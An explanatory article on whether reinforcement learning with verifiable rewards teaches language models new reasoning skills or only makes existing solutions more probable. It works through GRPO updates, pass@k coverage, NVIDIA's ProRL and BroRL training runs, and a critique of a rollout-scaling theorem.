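# Evidence that reinforcement learning teaches language models skills they did not have before

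## What is in dispute, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually fine-tune it on worked examples, and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

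Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what it adds. According to the sharpening view, it only raises the probability of solutions that the model could already produce. The rival view is that it can also teach a model new skills. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still treats the question as open. The answer affects where developers should invest. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that if reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, the base model limits what can be achieved, and better pretraining and data are the wiser investment.

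Every test of the dispute compares a trained model with its starting model, meaning the same model just before reinforcement learning begins. The starting model may be a base model or one that has already been fine-tuned. Readers need to know which, because a skill seen after reinforcement learning could have come from the earlier fine-tuning.

### Rollouts and verifiable rewards

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was made. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models used a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements of quality. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs unit tests, which check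 that the code returns the right outputs.

A rollout is one complete answer, including its reasoning, that the model produces during training. A binary reward is 1 for a fully correct rollout and 0 for any other. It depends only on the final result, so a muddled argument that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. A dense reward gives partial credit, for instance for the share of unit tests a program passes or for each good step in an argument.

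A single rollout on a given problem has some probability *p* of being correct. Under a binary reward, *p* is also the expected reward, so RLVR amounts to raising *p* across the training problems.

### One GRPO update

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that scores each rollout against the others drawn for the same problem. DeepSeek's researchers drew 64 rollouts per question. Eight are enough to show how an update works:

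1. The model samples eight answers to one problem. Suppose two are correct.
2. The checker returns the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433.
3. Each rollout receives an advantage, *A* = (reward − average) / standard deviation. A correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.
4. The training step pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts, with weight 1.73, and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, with weight 0.58.

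The slightly changed model then samples a new group. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the original version also penalises distance from a reference model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistake in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule for binary rewards: the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones. For a group of eight:

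| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group, so it can make a rare behaviour common fairly quickly once it has appeared. If every rollout in a group fails, the average reward is 0, every reward equals the average, and the problem doesn't change the model. The same happens if every rollout succeeds, because the average is then 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general result that GRPO learns only from problems whose rollouts earn different rewards.

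The obstacle to learning new skills is groups in which every rollout is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in ten thousand tries (*p* = 0.0001), all eight rollouts fail in 99.92% of groups, and training would go through an average of about 1,250 groups on that problem before one contained a correct answer. With groups of 64, the average falls to about 157. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone, which can be large. On the hard problems in that study, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with only wrong rollouts correlated at −0.86 with the model's performance over the course of training, though part of that correlation is automatic, since a better model leaves fewer problems entirely unsolved.

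An all-wrong group gives no training signal because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and other rules avoid this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one, so that an all-wrong group still makes its failed answers less probable. On average this raises the chance of success, but only weakly when *p* is tiny, because eight failures contain no example of a correct answer.

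### Pass@k

Ordinary accuracy cannot settle the dispute. If a model goes from 30% to 60% on a benchmark, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become steadier on problems that it used to solve now and then. Researchers therefore give each model many attempts and compute pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

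pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the problem with *p* = 0.0001, pass@128 is 1 − 0.9999^128, or about 1.3%, and pass@1024 is about 9.7%. It would take about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing a correct answer. An evaluator who draws a thousand answers to this problem will usually conclude that the model cannot solve it. Qu (2026) stresses in *Primitives and Paths* that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

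Evaluators don't know *p*, so they draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and compute the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include at least one correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this method because using the measured success rate *c*/*n* in place of *p* in the formula gives values that are consistently too low.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as *k* grows. For example, on a benchmark of 100 problems, model A might solve each problem 5% of the time, while model B solves 80 of them half the time and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, B leads by 40% to 5%. With 128 attempts, A leads by 99.9% to 80%. Pass@k measures reliability at small *k* and coverage at large *k*, where coverage is the share of problems a model can solve at all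 within *k* attempts.

### The case for sharpening

In an early comparison, DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning made the majority vote over many samples from their 7-billion-parameter model more accurate but did not improve pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. They suspected that training had raised the probability of correct answers that were already among the model's likeliest, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

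Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the systematic version in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from two open families, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion), with versions that another team had trained by GRPO on standard mathematics problems. The trained models led at small *k*, but with *k* in the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128.

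The same team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on 821 held-out olympiad-level problems:

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, while accuracy rose from 9.9% to 42.5%. The lack of any real gain at large *k* is better supported than the loss. When the team compared six algorithms on the same held-out problems, three finished at or just above the starting model at *k* = 256. The best reached 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the starting model.

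The lists of problems each model solved support the same conclusion. On AIME24, a set of thirty competition problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a comparison on coding problems that began with a fine-tuned model, the trained model solved one problem that the starting model did not.

A model could get an AIME problem right by guessing. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model had answered. Of the six problems they could judge for the base model, five had at least one valid solution, as did four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but the curves had the same shape on coding problems, where passing every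 unit test by luck is close to impossible.

The method seems able to detect an expansion when there is one. A Qwen model of the same size that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored above its own base model at every *k*. Later work has reproduced the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that pass@256 dropped below the starting model's after about 300 steps while pass@1 kept rising. They attribute the drop to interference between training problems, which is one of several explanations for lost coverage. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a newer model, Qwen3-14B, gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64.

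Contrary results come mostly from agents, models that act over several turns and see the consequences. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts (*k*) grew, across several models and training algorithms. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the starting model had missed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the starting model had solved. The margin is small, and they attribute it to a shift in weight among search strategies the starting model already had, which is close to what a defender of the sharpening view would expect.

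### What would count against it

The sharpening view would be hard to defend if the starting model failed a problem in every one of many samples and the trained model then solved it reliably. Both conditions are needed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) sorts problems into four groups: those solvable by both models, by neither, by the starting model only ("forgotten") and by the trained model only ("newly solved"). A problem counts as solvable if a model gets at least one correct answer in 256 samples. If both models solve a problem 0.27% of the time, each has an even chance of never solving it in 256 samples. Even if training changed nothing, that problem would count as newly solved a quarter of the time and as forgotten equally often. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence, but a jump from no successes to most attempts correct would be much stronger.

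Making a rare behaviour common is not enough to show that training taught a new skill. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 initially produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Training with a binary reward failed, while training with a dense reward raised the rate to nearly 50%. The experiment was meant to challenge the sharpening view, and it does show that the choice of reward can determine whether a model learns. But at a rate of 0.5%, the solution would appear at least once in 1,024 samples more than 99% of the time, so the starting model could already produce it.

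Researchers have looked for stronger evidence in three ways. One is to train for much longer, or on many more kinds of task. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k at large *k* improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They did not claim to know what further scale would do.

Another test is to invent tasks that pretraining text is unlikely to have contained, usually with a program that generates new problems at any difficulty. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that had failed every sampled attempt at a family of synthetic coding problems reached near-perfect accuracy after a long stretch of training with almost no reward.

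The remaining approach, composition, tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it can already carry out separately. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model that had learned functions *f* and *g* separately, but had never seen *f*(*g*(*x*)), learned the combination through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, a model with the individual skills made no progress on chained problems unless its earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains.

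## Does longer or wider training let a model solve problems it could not solve before?

Most reinforcement learning experiments on language models use one kind of problem and last a few hundred steps, where a step is one round of sampling answers and updating the model. Yue and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for 450 steps. Researchers at NVIDIA argue that such runs are too short and too narrow to show what reinforcement learning can do. In May 2025 they introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on several kinds of task.

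This account of the original ProRL paper relies on later papers. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claimed that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the starting model fails even when sampled many times. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that the evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, and objects that a large, mixed training set makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. If ProRL's claim holds, though, it comes close to the kind of evidence that the sharpening view cannot easily explain.

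### How to keep training for thousands of steps

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, July 2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes the training recipe. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a small Qwen model that had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so it is not a base model. It could write long, coherent chains of reasoning before reinforcement learning, and a strategy it shows afterwards may have come from R1.

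The training set has 136,000 problems of five kinds:

| Task | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | Binary |
| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed |
| Science | 25,000 | Binary |
| Logic puzzles, which a program generates | 37,000 | Dense |
| Following instructions (such as "write three paragraphs") | 10,000 | Dense |

Long runs tend to fail through entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one of them has 99% of the probability. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards whatever has earned reward, so entropy falls, sometimes sharply and early. The model then writes nearly the same answer every time, and those answers earn the same reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts, so it stops learning.

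One countermeasure is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more varied. At a temperature of 0.6, reward and AIME24 scores fell early in training. At 1.2, reward started lower but climbed steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The team found that a high temperature only delays the collapse, so they combined it with four other measures.

They took two of these from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The first changes GRPO's clipping. GRPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it, and gives no credit for pushing this ratio outside a fixed band. The band is normally symmetric around 1, but the NVIDIA team set it from 0.8 to 1.4. The higher ceiling gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. For example, a token at 1% can earn credit for rising to 1.4% in one update, instead of 1.2% under a ceiling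 of 1.2. This setting slowed the loss of entropy and gave the best validation scores. Raising the floor to 0.9 also raised entropy, but the model learned less, so higher entropy alone does not improve learning.

DAPO's other measure is to skip any problem whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, which fills each batch with problems that GRPO can learn from. Validation scores rose faster as a result. This filtering doesn't help the model learn the hardest problems, because training skips a problem until at least one of its rollouts is correct.

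The team also added a small penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, initially the starting model. Training subtracts 0.0001 times this divergence from the objective, which discourages the model from abandoning the reference model's broader range of answers. Other groups had dropped the penalty, arguing that a model has to move away from its starting point to learn. Liu, Diao and their co-authors think this applies mainly to base models, and found that the penalty made training more stable when the starting model could already reason.

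The penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference, until it dominates the objective and the updates shrink. The remedy is a periodic reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer (the routine that turns gradients into updates). The penalty then keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, so it can still protect against entropy collapse while the model moves far from its starting point over several resets. When the first run was extended without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply, and a reset restored it.

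The full training sequence had eight runs, each of which responded to what went wrong in the previous one:

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, 16 rollouts per problem, 8,000-token window | Scores rise, then become unstable |
| 2 | Reset, same set-up | Scores rise again |
| 3 | Instruction following joins the mix | The model begins to repeat its answer without stopping |
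| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that do not end properly | Answers shorten a little, gains flatten |
| 6–7 | 32 rollouts per problem, two resets | Scores and answer lengths rise |
| 8 | 16 rollouts, 16,000-token window | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs. The team decided manually when to reset and what to change, based on the model's performance on a validation set. That set included parts of AIME24, Codeforces and three other benchmarks on which the team later reported results, so the final scores are probably a little too high.

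### What the gains at one attempt can show

The trained model improved on its starting model by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Elsewhere, the same report gives gains of 15.7 for mathematics, 25.9 for science and 22.0 for instruction following. The model also performed about as well as two models of the same size, one specialised in mathematics and the other in programming, so training on a wider range of tasks does not seem to have hurt its performance much.

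These gains are in pass@1 or, for puzzles and instruction following, in the average partial-credit score over 16 attempts. Sharpening could also produce them, since Yue and colleagues' model improved in pass@1 while its coverage fell.

The largest gain, 54.8 points, is also the hardest to interpret. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles, and the team found that it consistently put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the answer tags the instructions asked for, so the checker marked them wrong. Accuracy on these easy puzzles became high after training, which the team took as a sign that a format is easy to learn. The report does not establish how much of the gain came from learning the format and how much from better reasoning. On harder categories, including games and abstract pattern puzzles, the model often made no meaningful progress. The team blamed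 missing reasoning skills or background knowledge and suggested fine-tuning on extra data first, which fits poorly with the idea that long training can supply missing skills.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates format from reasoning more carefully. A short training run mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. The researchers then resumed training from an apparent plateau, and after 2,000 more steps accuracy under a lenient marking scheme had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training added something besides format. They also examined 29 grade-school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning but right afterward. The starting model solved 23.5% of them on a single sample and could already solve all 29 within 64 samples.

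### Thousands of attempts per problem

NVIDIA continued training to 3,000 steps with a second version, ProRL v2. According to *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA lowered the upper clipping bound from 1.4 to 1.28, alternately applied and removed a penalty on long answers during training, and performed resets every 200 to 500 steps without restarting the optimizer.

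ProRL v2 also changed how advantages are computed. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, while GRPO divides by that of each prompt's group of rollouts. Under GRPO, a lone success among 16 rollouts gets almost four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. Under ProRL v2, it gets just under twice the advantage. The new rule is more stable with small groups but gives less weight to rare successes.

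NVIDIA claims that pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over thousands of training steps, and that the model reached strong pass rates on tasks the starting model had always failed. NVIDIA also reports that the trained model's answers share fewer word sequences with pretraining text, and takes this as a sign of true innovation. This is weak evidence, since a model can change its wording without learning a new skill.

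The best check on these claims is *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Four of its eight authors also worked on ProRL, so it is not the work of hostile outsiders. The researchers gave the first ProRL model and its starting model up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, 2,048 at each question in science, programming, factual knowledge and other fields, and up to 16,384 at some logic puzzles. They also rewrote the formatting instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer, such as a fraction in LaTeX or a row of digits without spaces. The starting model had been losing marks for formatting, which the original ProRL scores did not account for.

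The puzzle results fall into several patterns. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer, for the first ProRL model:

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
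| One-row pattern puzzles | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Boxnet (answers in a structured list) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

Dice shows most clearly why testing a model with only a few attempts per problem can be misleading. The starting model solved no problems with one, two or four attempts at each, but solved all of them with 8,192.

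The most impressive result is graph colouring with 20 vertices, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. ProRL solved 88.1% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within eight, while the starting model solved none on the first attempt and 90.1% within 4,096. A colouring of 20 points is hard to get right by luck, so the starting model evidently had some ability, and training made it much more reliable. The starting model's results are also noisy. Its score rises from 40.6% at 1,024 attempts to 76.2% at 2,048, but doubling the number of independent samples should on average raise it to no more than about 65%.

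Boxnet and the one-row pattern puzzles are better candidates for new ability, because ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. But the starting model was still improving when sampling stopped, and ProRL failed half of the boxnet problems after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at combining steps it could already carry out unreliably. They think the gains may also reflect better formatting of answers, even with their more generous marking.

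On the other benchmarks, which have about 3,400 questions, ProRL v2 solved 48 that the starting model never solved in 2,048 attempts, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics. The starting model might have solved some of the 48 with more attempts, since a model that fails 2,048 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 0.15% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

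The same caution applies to the losses. On AIME24, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. But 8,192 uniformly random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 99.97% of the time, so with that many attempts, a model whose wrong answers are more scattered can get more problems right by luck. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead attributes falling coverage to overtraining, which can hide real gains.

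Most of the gains lie outside mathematics, which fits the findings of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Pretraining covers standard mathematics heavily. ProRL's puzzles fit these conditions better, so the breadth of its training may matter as much as the length.

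### Stalling at 3,000 steps, and 512 rollouts

ProRL v2 had more or less stopped improving by 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took this stalled model and changed the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. They argue that the plateau comes from too little exploration and is not a limit of reinforcement learning itself. For comparison, they also continued the old recipe with 16 rollouts. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* later added a longer run. All the scores are pass@1, averaged over the benchmarks in each field:

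| Training after step 3,000 | Hours on 64 GPUs | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 steps, 16 rollouts | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 steps, 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 steps, 512 rollouts | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 419 steps, 512 rollouts | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

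With 16 rollouts, the model gained little in mathematics and lost most of an early gain on puzzles. With 512, it kept improving in mathematics, programming and puzzles. The longest run with 512 rollouts used almost three times as many hours as the longest run with 16, so only the rows at around 130 hours allow a fair comparison. In those rows, the model trained with 512 rollouts scored 0.83 points higher in mathematics, 0.74 higher in programming and 1.37 higher on puzzles.

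Two thirds of the lead in mathematics comes from AIME24, where it amounts to one more of the thirty problems solved per attempt. Liu and colleagues compared the two models problem by problem on more than 10,000 results. The average difference was highly significant (*p* = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷) but only 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. They point out that large gains were unlikely because the model had already trained for 3,000 steps and had only about 100 more in this comparison.

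Part of the advantage of larger groups comes from efficiency. Prompt filtering kept 62% of the rollouts with groups of 512, compared with 41% with groups of 16. The GPUs also produced 72.4 answers a second, up from 36.5, because generating many answers to one prompt makes better use of the hardware.

Larger groups also seem to help with rare successes, but the advantage is smaller than it looks because they find no more correct answers per rollout. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer and a group of 512 has a 40% chance, but 32 groups of 16 on the same problem also have a 40% chance between them. Larger groups concentrate the search on fewer problems (128 per step, compared with 512 in the old recipe) and make the filter less likely to discard the failures that surround a rare success.

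As the number of rollouts increased, each batch became eight times as large, and the team raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. No run separates the effect of the extra rollouts from that of the higher learning rate. The team also did not try sizes between 16 and 512, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### The mass-balance theorem

Liu and colleagues support their choice with a theorem about how one update changes the probability of a correct answer. It treats an answer as a single token, which is either correct or wrong. The model draws *N* tokens. A sampled correct token earns the reward *R*₊ and a sampled wrong one earns *R*₋, while tokens that nobody sampled get 0. Write *Q* for the total probability of all correct tokens and *W* for that of all wrong ones, so that *Q* + *W* = 1. The remaining quantities are:

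- *S*, the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens
- *A*, the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens
- *B*, the same sum for the sampled wrong tokens
- *U*₊ and *U*₋, the same sums for the correct and wrong tokens that nobody sampled

With η for the learning rate, the change in *Q* after one small update is

Δ*Q* = (η/*N*) × [(*R*₊ − *S*)·*W*·*A* + (*S* − *R*₋)·*Q*·*B* + *S*·(*Q*·*U*₋ − *W*·*U*₊)]

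The part with *A* is the gain from rewarding sampled correct tokens, which takes probability from the wrong ones. The part with *B* is the gain from penalising sampled wrong tokens, which frees probability for the correct ones. Neither gain can be negative. The part with *U*₊ and *U*₋ is the side effect on unsampled tokens, and it can be positive or negative.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens. Two are correct, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and two are wrong, with 0.4 and 0.3. The model samples the first of each pair, and the rewards are +1 and −1. Then *Q* = 0.3, *W* = 0.7, *S* = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, *A* = 0.04, *B* = 0.16, *U*₊ = 0.01 and *U*₋ = 0.09. In units of η/*N*:

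| Source of the change | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled correct token | 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.04 | 0.0336 |
| Sampled wrong token | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.16 | 0.0384 |
| Unsampled tokens | −0.2 × (0.3 × 0.09 − 0.7 × 0.01) | −0.0040 |
| Total | | 0.0680 |

The correct tokens gain 0.068 in all. The loss of 0.004 occurs because the sampled tokens had a negative reward on balance (*S* is below zero), which lifts the unsampled tokens. The unsampled wrong token is more probable than the unsampled correct one, so it gets a larger lift. If the model had sampled all four tokens, *U*₊, *U*₋ and the side effect would all be zero.

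The side effect can also outweigh the gains. Suppose the one sampled token is correct but has a probability of only 1%, while another correct token has 50% and the remaining 49% is spread thinly over many wrong ones. Rewarding the rare token lowers the common correct token's probability by more than it raises the rare one's, so the total probability of a correct answer falls. With more samples, the common token would almost certainly appear. A token with probability *p* is missing from *N* samples with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so its expected contribution to *U*₊ or *U*₋ is *p*²(1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that a large enough group makes *Q* rise.

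They checked this in a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, over 1,000 updates and with *N* between 4 and 51,200. Larger groups raised the total probability of the correct tokens faster and with fewer setbacks. Some correct tokens lost probability during training with small groups, but none did with very large ones.

### How far the theorem carries

ProRL's answers average about 6,500 tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, according to Wu and colleagues, far longer than the single token the theorem assumes. Treating each complete answer as one token in a huge vocabulary does not rescue the theorem's argument for larger groups. Any particular answer of that length has a probability far below 1 in 512, so (1 − *p*)^*N* stays close to 1 whether *N* is 16 or 512, and the unsampled part barely shrinks. Applying the theorem separately to each position in the text does not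 work well either, because most tokens in a chain of reasoning are neither correct nor wrong by themselves, and rollouts diverge so soon that most later positions occur in only one of them.

The theorem also uses a simplified objective, in which the update multiplies each reward by the token's probability. The training recipe instead subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get an advantage, then multiplies that by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. With the recipe's objective, the first update on a complete group leaves the raw scores of unsampled tokens unchanged, because the advantages add up to zero. In the four-token example, the contributions become 0.14, 0.12 and 0, in units of η/*N*. An individual correct token can still lose probability when the others gain, but the total probability of correct tokens cannot fall in that first update, even with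 a small group. The harmful side effect that larger groups are meant to prevent may therefore come largely from the simplification. The simulation cannot show whether it does, because it also multiplies by the probability.

Its starting point is also favourable, because the correct tokens hold 7.8% of the probability without any head start and about 63% with the optional one that Liu and colleagues describe. The theorem guarantees little for the problems at issue in the dispute over sharpening, where the chance of success is close to zero. If no correct token appears among the samples, *A* is zero, and the gain from penalising wrong tokens is proportional to *Q*, which is almost zero.

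Other simplifications matter less for the choice of *N* but still limit the conclusion. The theorem assumes each token's score can change independently, but in a real network an update on one problem changes the answers to others, so a guarantee for one problem does not extend to a benchmark. The theorem also applies to every step of training, including the first 3,000, when 16 rollouts worked well, so something else must have changed by the time the model stalled.

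### Fresh problems also restart a stalled model

Two other groups of experiments suggest that the training data had become less useful. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) tested the stalled ProRL v2 model on its own 136,000 training problems, with 16 rollouts each. Only about 25% of the problems still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. On the rest, the model always succeeded or always failed.

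They then made more than 700,000 new tasks from text that a program cannot normally check, such as textbook answers and proofs. A stronger model removed a few key steps from each passage and wrote plausible wrong replacements, and the model in training had to pick the original steps from a list. About 70% of these tasks gave mixed results. After another 1,100 GPU hours of training with the new tasks added, the model gained 3.48 points on science benchmarks, compared with 0.13 when it continued on the old data alone.

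*RLVE* (2025) reports that the same model also began improving again when trained on 400 kinds of procedurally generated task, whose difficulty rises with the model's ability. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, compared with 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours when training continued on the original data. The training tasks were not modelled on these ordinary benchmarks, so some of the improvement carried over to different problems.

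The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of problems. *RLVE* trained four different starting models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of task, and for each model, accuracy on 50 unseen kinds rose with every increase. A single kind of task can supply unlimited problems without producing these gains. Training also stalled when the difficulty was fixed. If the problems were too easy, the model mastered them all and stopped learning, and if their difficulty ranged too widely, only a small share were at a useful level.

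These results are compatible with BroRL's, since using 512 rollouts also produces both correct and incorrect answers on some problems that had seemed hopeless or fully mastered. But they weaken the claim that too few rollouts caused the plateau, because the model started improving again with small rollout groups and new problems. Stronger models also run out of useful problems sooner. When Lu and colleagues applied the ProRL recipe to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, it levelled off or got worse after only 300 steps, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved for more than 2,000. Continuing to train the larger model on the old data lowered its score by 0.79 points, while adding the new tasks raised it by 2.27.

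## Why can a model learn new problems while its overall coverage falls?

Coverage is an average over many problems, so a fall in coverage shows only that a model lost more problems than it gained. *What Broke & Why* treats such a fall as evidence that reinforcement learning finds essentially no problems that the starting model couldn't solve. Its test set has 30 problems, so the 3.4-point fall at pass@64 is a net loss of one. The model could, for example, have gained three problems and lost four.

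Jinkun Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) that standard RLVR lowers coverage even while the model learns to solve new problems. They blame overtraining, which here means continuing to update the model on problems it already solves often enough for them to count as covered.

### Why most updates cannot add a solvable problem

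Differentiating the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with respect to *p* gives the marginal value of a small improvement on one problem:

d(pass@k)/d*p* = *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

At *k* = 256, this value starts at 256 and vanishes quickly as *p* grows:

| *p* | Pass@256 | Marginal value | Chance that 8 rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 256 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 198 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.4% | 19.7 | 92.3% |
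| 5% | 99.9998% | 0.0005 | 66.3% |
| 12.5% | almost exactly 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 34.4% |

Raising *p* from 0 to 1% lifts pass@256 from nothing to 92%. Raising it from 5% to 6% adds about 0.0002 percentage points.

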